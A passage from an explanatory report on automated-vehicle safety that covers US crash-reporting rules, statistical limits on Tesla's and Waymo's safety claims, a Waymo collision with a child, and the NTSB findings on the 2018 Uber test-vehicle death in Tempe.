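| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | Not on this ground alone |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | Monthly | No |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | Monthly | No |

The order is broad in some respects. If a test car brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide, the company may have to report the crash even if nothing touched the test car, because the definition includes contributing to someone else's collision. A company must also report on the basis of an allegation, before verifying it.

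The crash data still have large gaps. If another vehicle bumps a stationary robotaxi and does less than $1,000 of damage, the company usually doesn't have to report it. The previous version of the order required reports of all ADS crashes, as NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains, so a drop in reports after June 2025 would not prove that the roads had become safer. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden on companies, so the data also leave out cases where a pedestrian jumps out of the way in time.

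It can also be hard to tell who got hurt. A trip to hospital makes a crash reportable whether the injured person was inside or outside the test vehicle. The form records the highest severity of injury alleged and what the vehicle hit, so analysts can pick out collisions with pedestrians. But in a collision between two cars, the narrative may be the only place to find out whether the robotaxi's passenger or the other driver was injured, and it is one of three fields that companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

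The most serious gap is mileage. NHTSA warns on its public data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far they drive, and that it has not adjusted the crash counts for either. NHTSA expected to receive about 5,425 reports of ADS crashes a year under the amended order. Without mileage, nobody can tell from this number whether automated vehicles crash often or rarely.

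NHTSA defended this choice in May 2026, describing the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects rather than a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. This is reasonable for an investigator looking for a defect, who mainly needs to know that a car drove into a gate and can get the mileage later. But a city council needs the mileage to tell whether a trial is becoming safer, and it cannot open a federal investigation to get it.

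Collecting mileage is feasible. The California DMV publishes the distances that companies with testing permits drive each year. Chen and Shladover note that companies stopped reporting mileage to the department once they moved from testing to commercial deployment, although another state agency still collected some of it. NHTSA plans to turn the federal order into a permanent regulation, which would be a good opportunity to add a mileage field.

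### Tesla's crash counts

Tesla's robotaxi service shows how hard it is to measure risk from these reports. It opened in Austin in June 2025, with employees on board to monitor the cars. By February 2026, the company had reported 14 crashes, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The number of Tesla reports in NHTSA's file for automated driving systems then rose from 22 in July 2026 to 43 in November, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none of the 43 happened on a highway.

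Journalists have tried to turn such counts into rates. In an early attempt, Electrek calculated one Tesla crash per 62,500 miles and one Waymo crash per 98,600 miles. The Tesla figure came from four crashes in 250,000 miles. If crashes happen at random, four observed crashes are compatible with a true average of about 1.1 to 10.2 over that distance, so Tesla's rate could have been anything from one crash per 24,000 miles to one per 230,000, a range that includes Waymo's. The Waymo figure is also flawed because it divides all 1,267 crashes in the federal reports by the company's driverless miles, although the order also covers vehicles with safety drivers.

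Later estimates used more crashes. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, calculated one crash per 55,000 miles from nine crashes, and Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of one per 57,000 over roughly 800,000 paid miles. Jacobs compared the Tesla figure with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 after allowing for crashes not reported to police. But Tesla's crashes included a collision with an animal and a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph, and a fair comparison would count the same sort of event for human drivers. Dividing by paid miles also inflates the rate if some of the crashes happened between paid rides.

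Other problems with the data probably make Tesla look safer than it is. During this period, a monitor sat in the car and could stop it, so the software alone might have crashed more often. In some crashes, a human was driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in which remote operators were driving, one of whom drove over a curb into a metal fence. The public can learn something from those crashes about the danger of the service, but not much about the driving software.

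The trend is also disputed. In a highly critical blog post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues that Tesla's robotaxi crashes are growing faster than its mileage. Federal crash reports roughly doubled between July and November, while the driverless mileage Tesla announced rose about eightfold between July and October. These figures appear to contradict Motorhead, but the reports include crashes with monitors on board, while the announced mileage excludes trips with monitors. Only Tesla has the figures that could resolve the dispute.

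In November 2026, Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* a total of eight crashes for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, two months after its public launch. The table uses AutoGuide's breakdown. AutoGuide discloses that its article was written using AI and then edited, so it is safer to check details against the federal files before relying on them.

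| Federal file | Place | Speed before crash | What happened | Reported injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | Austin | 5 mph | Drove into a water-filled pothole | None |
| ADS | Austin | Stopped | Another vehicle backed into it | None |
| ADS | Austin | Stopped | A pickup truck hit it from behind | None |
| ADS | Austin | Up to 3 mph | Crossed a sidewalk and dropped off a curb | None |
| Level 2 | Philadelphia | 53 mph | Collision with a car | Unknown |
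| Level 2 | Austin | 5 mph | Collision with an SUV | Minor, taken to hospital |
| Level 2 | Lehi, Utah | 11 mph | Collision with an SUV | Minor |
| Level 2 | Tampa | Stopped | Collision with a car | None |

The four Level 2 crashes involved prototypes with steering wheels and human test drivers. They look more serious than the driverless ones. AutoGuide attributes this to where and how fast the cars were driving, which is probably part of the explanation, but the reporting rules also contribute. Tesla does not have to report a Level 2 prototype scraping a pole at 2 mph, so minor crashes are less likely to appear in the Level 2 file. Consumer Reports criticized the 2025 amendment for narrowing the rules further by exempting Level 2 crashes in which the vehicle only had to be towed away.

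These prototypes may not belong in the Level 2 file. NHTSA's order defines an automated driving system to include any prototype meant to become one "in its mature form", whether or not a safety operator is present. A Cybercab with a test driver seems to fit that definition. Tesla might answer that the prototypes were running its driver-assistance software at the time. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have sometimes put crashes in the wrong category and says it is working with them to correct this.

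Tesla had the crash narratives redacted, so the public data, as AutoGuide describes them, don't show whether the person injured in each of the two injury crashes was in the Cybercab or the SUV. The most worrying crash for pedestrians may be one that hurt nobody, in which a car crossed a sidewalk at 3 mph. That is walking pace, but the car shouldn't have been there, and it was a matter of luck whether someone was standing in its way.

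### What a clean record proves

On October 21, 2026, Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. To judge such a claim, suppose that injuries happen at random at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The probability of no injuries in *n* miles is then exp(−λ*n*), the same formula that gave the chance of not yet having met a hazard.

A safe fleet will probably have a clean record, but a more dangerous one may have a clean record by luck. The usual way to limit the role of luck is to find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

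exp(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three gives 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the rate of an event after *n* miles without one. The true rate may be far lower.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The figure follows from the rule: the American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

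Even this would only establish an upper limit on the death rate. A random count of *N* deaths has a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.96/√*N*, so measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Bloomfield and colleagues start from a much lower human rate of 2 to 3 deaths per billion miles, for which the rule of three requires between 1 and 1.5 billion miles without a death. They cite RAND's conclusion that developers cannot simply "drive their way to safety" and treat it as a reason to rely on simulation. But the calculation also means that a developer with a few million test miles and no deaths has shown almost nothing about whether its vehicles kill people more often than human drivers do.

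Injuries are more common than deaths, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles. With no recorded injuries in 3.11 million miles, Tesla's upper bound is 3 divided by 3.11 million, or about 0.96 injuries per million miles. RAND used a national human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million. Tesla's bound is above this, so its record doesn't rule out a rate higher than the human one. At the human rate, 3.11 million miles would produce an average of 2.4 injuries, with a 9% chance of none.

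However, this result depends heavily on the benchmark. In July 2026, Tesla had announced 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident, as Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reported. Live in the Future calculated that a human driver would have had a 35% chance of doing equally well, which implies a benchmark of about 2.8 incidents per million miles. If that were the right human injury rate for the streets where Tesla operates, the chance of a clean 3.11 million miles would be about 0.02%, and Tesla's later claim would be strong evidence that it was safer than human drivers there. With the national rate, the evidence is suggestive at best. The right figure would come from human drivers on the same streets, at the same times and at similar speeds, but most of the debate over Tesla's claim has not used one.

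According to AutoGuide, the claim's 3.11 million miles exclude driving with safety monitors and all driving by Cybercab prototypes with steering wheels. The count begins in January 2026, so it also excludes the two robotaxi crashes with minor injuries in July and October 2025. These exclusions are defensible for measuring how safe the cars are when nobody supervises them, but not for measuring how much harm Tesla's trials have done, because the people in Lehi and Austin shared the road with a trial too.

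Even the driverless miles come mostly from slow streets and parking lots. The upper bound of 0.96 applies to those conditions, not to a Cybercab travelling at 53 mph on a highway. A clean record is also less impressive than it looks if the company chose when to announce its mileage and would have kept quiet after an injury.

### What happens when the software changes

The rule of three applies only if the rate stays constant, but the purpose of a trial is to change it. Suppose Tesla drove its 3.11 million miles with ten successive versions of the software, in equal shares. The newest version would have driven only 311,000 miles. If the earlier versions provided no evidence about it, the upper bound on its injury rate would be about 9.6 per million miles, ten times the bound for the full mileage.

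Miles driven with earlier versions of the software are usually still evidence about the current version's safety, because successive versions have a lot in common. If the latest update changed only how the car chooses a parking space, most of the old miles still count. But it is hard to decide how many count, because retraining a neural network to recognize smoke may make it slightly worse at recognizing wheelchairs.

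Updates are probably improvements on average. But a developer may replace a version before its faults have had time to cause an injury, as in the earlier example of weekly releases, and the next version may have the same faults.

A developer can reduce this problem by keeping each version in service longer, but that delays fixes for known faults. A large cumulative mileage total is therefore weaker evidence about the current software than it appears to be.

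### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo has driven enough driverless miles to estimate crash rates, rather than only upper bounds on them. Waymo (2026) compares more than 220 million miles driven through March 2026 with human driving in the same areas. The company reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any reported injury. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Fortune (2026) reports that the reductions at 127 million miles were 91% for serious-injury crashes and 80% for all injury crashes.

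Those are the company's own figures. In 2025 a team from Waymo led by Kristofer Kusano published an earlier version of the comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The team took Waymo's crash data from the company's reports to NHTSA and built a benchmark for human drivers in each area from police records and traffic mileage. They sorted the crashes into eleven types so that a reduction in one type could not hide an increase in another.

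The results for each crash type matter most for bystanders. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. They also had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The team found no crash type in which Waymo was clearly worse. There were 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, but this estimate rested on only a handful of crashes and was much less precise than the others. Empty robotaxis can't easily explain the results for pedestrians and cyclists, who can be hurt whether or not the car has a passenger.

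Independent researchers have found faults in companies' earlier comparisons of their vehicles with human drivers. Chen and Shladover criticize a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re for estimating how far insured human drivers had driven, and for combining data from San Francisco and Phoenix, where driving conditions are very different. They also show that the benchmark Cruise used may have counted some human crashes twice, which would have made human drivers look more dangerous. Kusano's team avoided some of these problems by using a separate benchmark for each area, but it worked for the company whose cars it was evaluating.

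Unreported crashes remain a source of uncertainty. If analysts assume that the police never hear about a third of human injury crashes, they raise the human rate to compensate. If the police actually hear about every one, an estimated 82% reduction shrinks to 73%. That difference is meaningful, but Waymo's injury crash rate would still be far below the human rate.

A more fundamental objection concerns which human drivers to use for comparison. A benchmark based on all crashes includes drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Chen and Shladover discuss a proposal by the safety researcher Philip Koopman to judge an automated vehicle against an attentive and unimpaired driver instead. A system could beat the average and still make mistakes that such a driver would not. From a public-health point of view, the average is the right comparison, since robotaxis may replace trips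 by drunk drivers as well as sober ones. But that comparison won't satisfy someone hit by a robotaxi in a situation any sober person would have handled.

Even Waymo's record is too short to tell us much about deaths. At the death rate RAND gives for human drivers, 220 million miles would produce about 2.4 deaths, so even a record with no deaths over that distance could have been luck. The 94% reduction combines serious and fatal injuries, so it cannot show how much the risk of death has changed.

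The evidence that Waymo's driverless cars injure fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do is strong, but it doesn't show that early trials, such as those of a newcomer's first prototype, are safe. Waymo's comparison starts after the company had decided that its software no longer needed anyone at the wheel, so it leaves out the years of supervised testing before that. Waymo's record also can't be assumed to hold for other companies. In San Francisco, driverless Cruise cars had more crashes per mile than Uber drivers, while Waymo's had fewer.

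### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car detected the child and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, according to CBS News. NHTSA described the child's injuries as minor.

According to Electrek, Waymo claims that its models show a human driver would have reacted more slowly and hit the child at twice the speed. A simple calculation shows that this is plausible. Under constant braking, the distance needed to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of the two speeds. If the car braked at 7 m/s², as in the earlier example of the pedestrian behind the van, slowing from 17 to 6 mph would take about 3.6 metres. A driver who started to brake 0.2 seconds later would cover 1.5 of those metres before braking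 and hit the child at about 12 mph. Many people would react at least 0.2 seconds later than a computer that is already monitoring the edge of the SUV.

Critics can accept all of this and still object to the car's initial speed of 17 mph. The model assumes a human driver in the same spot at the same speed and estimates how quickly that person would brake. A careful driver passing a double-parked SUV near a school might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA opened an investigation into, among other questions, whether the car had been cautious enough for its surroundings.

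At any constant braking strength, a car that can slow from 17 to 6 mph in a given distance can stop completely in that distance from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. So if the Waymo had approached about 1 mph more slowly and begun braking at the same point, it would have stopped just short of the child. The timing would have changed too, and the child might have run a little further into the lane. But the calculation suggests that approach speed mattered at least as much as reaction time.

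Waymo's claim and the criticism therefore compare the car with different human drivers. The car probably did better than a driver already going 17 mph would have, but probably worse than one who had slowed to 12 mph because children might be nearby. Measuring how fast local drivers pass double-parked cars on that street near the school, at the same time of day, would help settle which comparison is fairer.

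## How did a test vehicle come to kill a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018?

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first known case of an automated vehicle killing a pedestrian. The vehicle was driving itself and had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent most of that time looking down towards her phone.

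The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but its investigators had the vehicle's sensor data, video from inside the cabin and interviews with Uber's staff.

The vehicle was a Volvo XC90, a large SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had working street lights. The speed limit was 45 mph, which was also Uber's maximum test speed in the area. Herzberg was walking from the central median towards the right-hand kerb, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Signs on the median told pedestrians not to cross there, but a decorative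 brick pattern between the signs looked like a footpath.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The table shows how the software labelled Herzberg and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
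| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |
| 0 | 39 mph | | Impact |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains why the predictions were so poor. The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history. The label supplied a goal, so the software normally expected an object labelled as a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. The tracking history was a record of the object's earlier positions, which showed how it had been moving.

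If lidar detects an object at one spot and, half a second later, 0.7 metres further to the right, those two positions are enough to show that it is crossing the road at walking pace. But whenever Uber's software changed an object's label, it stopped using the earlier positions. It could not calculate speed from a single position, so after each change it usually treated Herzberg as stationary. If the label lasted long enough for a new history of positions to build up, the software used the goal assigned to that label and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Both predictions kept her out of the SUV's path. The label "other" had no goal, so the software treated an object with that label as an obstacle only if it was already in the SUV's path.

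The software never labelled the woman it hit as a pedestrian. It could recognize pedestrians, and it could predict that one would cross between intersections if it kept the label long enough to measure the person's movement. However, it never assigned crossing there as a goal, so without that measurement it had no basis for predicting a crossing. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019), a Bloomberg report in *Fortune*, ran under a headline saying that the car wasn't programmed to spot jaywalkers, which is roughly right but too simple.

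The lost history was arguably the worse flaw. Herzberg was moving steadily towards the SUV's lane, which made her a hazard however the software classified her. The SUV was about 107 metres away when its radar first detected her. Stopping from 44 mph in that distance takes a deceleration of about 1.8 m/s², which is ordinary braking for a red light.

The software detected the pedestrian partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. It still classified her as a stationary object, so it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, the car could no longer avoid her that way, and the software registered an emergency.

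### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber limited the car's automated braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk of 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so the second limit controlled how quickly the brakes could come on. An emergency was any situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding at least one of these limits.

When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and gave the safety driver time to take over. If the danger remained, the software calculated whether the car could still avoid a collision within its braking limits. If so, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less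 severe.

Under these rules, an emergency was a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve. After another second without braking, the car would be closer to the hazard and would need to brake even harder. It would therefore brake hard only if the hazard had moved or turned out to be less serious than it first seemed. If the emergency persisted, the rules left nearly everything to the safety driver. The software did not alert her when it began suppressing the braking, and the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

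Uber's reason was that its software might often detect hazards that did not exist, and that braking hard for a false alarm is itself dangerous. The company's records offer some support for this. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents they list in automated mode, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind, though the records don't show how many of those followed unnecessary braking. The NTSB accepted that a short pause could be reasonable in an unfinished system, but concluded that designing the system not to brake when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk to the public.

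The software recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Even if braking had begun at once, deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³ would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s². By the time the suppression ended, 0.2 seconds remained, enough to add just 1 m/s² of deceleration.

Based on its recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. The next table estimates the impact speed if the SUV had started braking at that moment. The estimates ignore the gentle slowing already under way for a planned right turn.

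| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once, roughly what police found the SUV could achieve on that road | Stops just short |

The last two rows are idealized, because no real brakes act instantly. If Uber had removed only the one-second suppression (second row), the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, or perhaps 31 mph if the braking had built on the slowing already under way. The limit on jerk mattered more. Raising it to 20 m/s³, as Uber later did, would have cut the impact energy by about two thirds compared with the actual crash.

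Even so, the main failure came earlier, when the software recognized the danger one second too late. Within both limits, the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop from that speed, so the software had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before the impact.

### Volvo's own brakes

The XC90 left the factory with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Volvo sold as City Safety. Both could detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked whenever a person was driving but switched off when Uber's software took control. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between commands from two systems.

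Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have responded. It ran 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing, varying her speed and angle in ways consistent with the video. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the expected impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the SUV slowed enough for Herzberg to walk clear in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

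City Safety would have braked only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognized the emergency, so the main difference was that it would have braked hard. The warning could also have helped, since a driver who looked up and braked fully within about 1.3 seconds of it would have stopped in time.

The simulation probably overstates somewhat how well Volvo's system would have performed. Volvo ran it and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The system's stated limits were also lower than the simulation might suggest. It could respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the SUV's speed at the time, and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. If the car could not avoid her, it would still have hit her at about 15 mph.

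Two outside tests support the conclusion that Volvo's system might not have prevented the crash but very likely would have made it much less severe. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, restaged the crash on a closed course with the same model of car at the same speed and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment could avoid an adult crossing the road at up to 37 mph.

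### The people who were supposed to notice

Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's test vehicles carried two employees. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other sat beside them and used a laptop to note anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter and gave both jobs to one person. The company told investigators that this let it put more test vehicles on the road. The lone operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody else was in the vehicle to notice if they stopped watching.

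Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Cabin video shows that on her last trip she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash and on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times. Her video-streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show no interaction.

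The safety driver last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

An attentive driver could probably have seen Herzberg earlier than the dashboard video suggests. KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". The video seems to support her, because Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much better there than the camera could. A police officer driving the SUV spotted a colleague in dark clothing with a bicycle from 637 feet away, nearly twice the distance at which the radar first detected Herzberg. The test was easier than real driving, since the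 officer was going 5 mph and presumably knew where to look.

The NTSB allowed for the SUV coming out of a curve, where drivers don't usually look far outside their own lane. It measured from the point where the road straightened, 243 feet (74 metres) and 3.9 seconds before the impact, and calculated that a driver then had 1.9 seconds to start braking as hard as possible. This estimate appears conservative, because the SUV needed about 22 metres to stop, which left 52 metres, or about 2.6 seconds at that speed, before braking had to begin. By either estimate, an attentive driver had enough time to stop and needed only part of it to slow down considerably.

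### The company behind them

Uber banned phone use in its test vehicles and could fire people for it. It had also installed the cameras that recorded Vasquez looking down. But supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. She had never been disciplined, and in the last quarter of 2017 she had received a performance reward.

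Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's occasional checks found 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and fired nine. More thorough checks would probably have found more violations.

Nobody at the testing unit had the sole job of asking such questions. The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without a background in safety management. According to Beene and Levin, Uber replied that it had safety policies and procedures, though no formal plan. It did have them, but applied some only sporadically. For example, its policy called for drug tests before hiring and after a crash, but Vasquez took neither.

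Uber trained its safety drivers to deal with jaywalkers, using motorized dummies for practice, but its software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A safety plan might well have caught this mismatch, the most basic in the trial. The drivers met jaywalkers routinely, and the test vehicles had covered the Mill Avenue route about 50,000 times. The company already knew about the hazard and did not need more test driving to discover it.

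### How the missing layers added up

Engineers put several layers of protection around an unreliable system so that one failure does not cause an accident. Each added layer can greatly reduce the risk if the layers fail independently. Suppose the driving software misses a pedestrian on a collision course, and the only other protection is a safety driver who looks down a third of the time, as Vasquez did on this trip. About one such miss in three could end in a crash. If Volvo's braking is also active and fails to prevent the collision in three cases out of 20, the figure falls to 1/3 × 3/20, or one in 20, and most of the remaining collisions would be slower.

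This estimate is crude, since the 34% comes from one driver on one trip and the three in 20 from a favourable simulation. But it shows how much difference one layer of protection can make, and what Uber gave up by removing layers separately, each for a reason that made some sense. Uber let its software delay braking because there was a safety driver, turned off Volvo's automatic braking because its own software was in control, and gave one employee two jobs because the tablet was easy to use. Each decision made safety depend more on the driver, yet Uber seldom checked whether she was watching the road.

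The NTSB found that any system under development should be expected to fail, so the danger it poses on public roads depends on its redundancies and on the measures taken to reduce the risk. Uber's faulty software would have been far less dangerous in a vehicle with working emergency brakes and two attentive employees.

### The official causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective supervision of its safety drivers and a lack of adequate ways to deal with automation complacency, the decline in watchfulness that comes from supervising a system that seldom fails. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were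 the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired.

Herzberg's blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, and the law required her to yield to vehicles where she crossed. The NTSB thought that the drug could have affected her perception or judgment, but could not establish whether she misjudged the SUV's speed, failed to see it or expected it to brake. Her crossing was still not an unusual event for a test vehicle. The city counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch in one day in June 2018, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. After the crash, the city replaced the brick pattern on the median with rocks.

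In an added statement, Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg refused to call the crash an accident because he considered it predictable except for its time and place. He applied the term "automation complacency" both to Vasquez, the safety driver, who had driven the route many times without trouble, and to Uber, which stopped putting a second employee in the car when testing seemed to be going well.

### What Uber changed

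Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. The company resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph.

By then Uber had changed the software. It now kept an object's history when the object's label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had removed the one-second suppression and allowed hard braking even when it would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. It had also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Volvo's warning and emergency braking now stayed on too. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's brake command should take priority. The companies had considered the two systems incompatible before the crash, but they solved the problem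 in about nine months.

Uber also went back to putting two employees in each vehicle. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited each person to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, down from ten hours' driving. The company set up a separate safety department under experienced managers and gave every employee a way to ask for testing to stop.

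Uber replayed the crash data through a September 2018 version of its software to see whether the changes would have mattered. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the impact. This result is encouraging, but the test is weak because Uber's engineers had studied the crash for six months, and it would have been surprising if the new version had failed on it. A better test would use other pedestrians whose movements the engineers had not seen, and who are hard to label because they have bicycles, shopping carts or wheelchairs.

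The lower speed may have been the most dependable change. At 25 mph, a car that recognizes an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, as the test vehicle did in Tempe, is about 13 metres away. It needs about 11 metres to stop under the new braking limits, so it would avoid the collision. But the lower speed also limits Uber's claim that false alarms had not increased since it removed the suppression, because the company had observed this only at up to 25 mph, and the original worry concerned a car travelling at up to 45 mph.

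The NTSB said the changes in staffing and monitoring began to address the deficiencies. Uber expected to take until 2024 to fully implement its safety management system, a company-wide method for finding and controlling risks. It sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles, in December 2020.

### Did the blame fall on the right person?

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. On September 15, 2020, Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, which carried a prison sentence of at least one year, according to KTNV. Nearly three years later, she pleaded guilty to a reduced charge of endangerment (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea, and she received three years of supervised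 probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the conviction could become a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether Vasquez, or anyone, can reasonably be expected to respond instantly when an automated system fails. It classifies the vehicle as Level 3, meaning that the system drives and a person must take over when alerted. If that described her job correctly, her defence would be strong, because the car first alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact and nobody can react that fast.

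But the classification is doubtful, because the NTSB says Uber intended the system to be Level 4, which would need no human fallback within its operating conditions. Neither level describes a safety driver's duty in an unfinished vehicle. Uber had told Vasquez to watch the road constantly, with her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, and not to wait for an alarm. Had she been watching, she would have had two to four seconds to respond. Many drivers lose concentration, but she chose to play a television show in a moving test vehicle, and she knew the rules. It seems fair to hold her partly responsible.

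The argument against blaming Vasquez alone is that Uber relied heavily on her attention but did little to secure it. Uber had found other safety drivers using phones, so it had reason to know this could happen. It had cameras that would have shown the problem and a second seat for someone who could have interrupted it. Uber, not Vasquez, also controlled the software and whether Volvo's automatic emergency braking was on. If Vasquez had followed the rules that night, Herzberg would probably have lived, but the next distracted safety driver would have had the same software, with Volvo's system still switched off.

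Defenders of the prosecution can answer that criminal law requires a person who acted recklessly or negligently, and that a series of defensible engineering decisions by different people does not easily amount to a crime. That may explain why prosecutors charged only Vasquez, but it is a weaker argument that the outcome matched the causes of the crash. Criminal charges usefully warn future safety drivers to put their phones away, but Uber could have achieved more by regularly watching a few minutes of its own video.

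## How well does a safety driver protect bystanders?

The safety driver in Tempe was distracted, and an attentive one could probably have saved Elaine Herzberg's life. But a single crash doesn't show how often safety drivers will miss a dangerous failure on ordinary shifts, which a developer needs to know when planning a trial.

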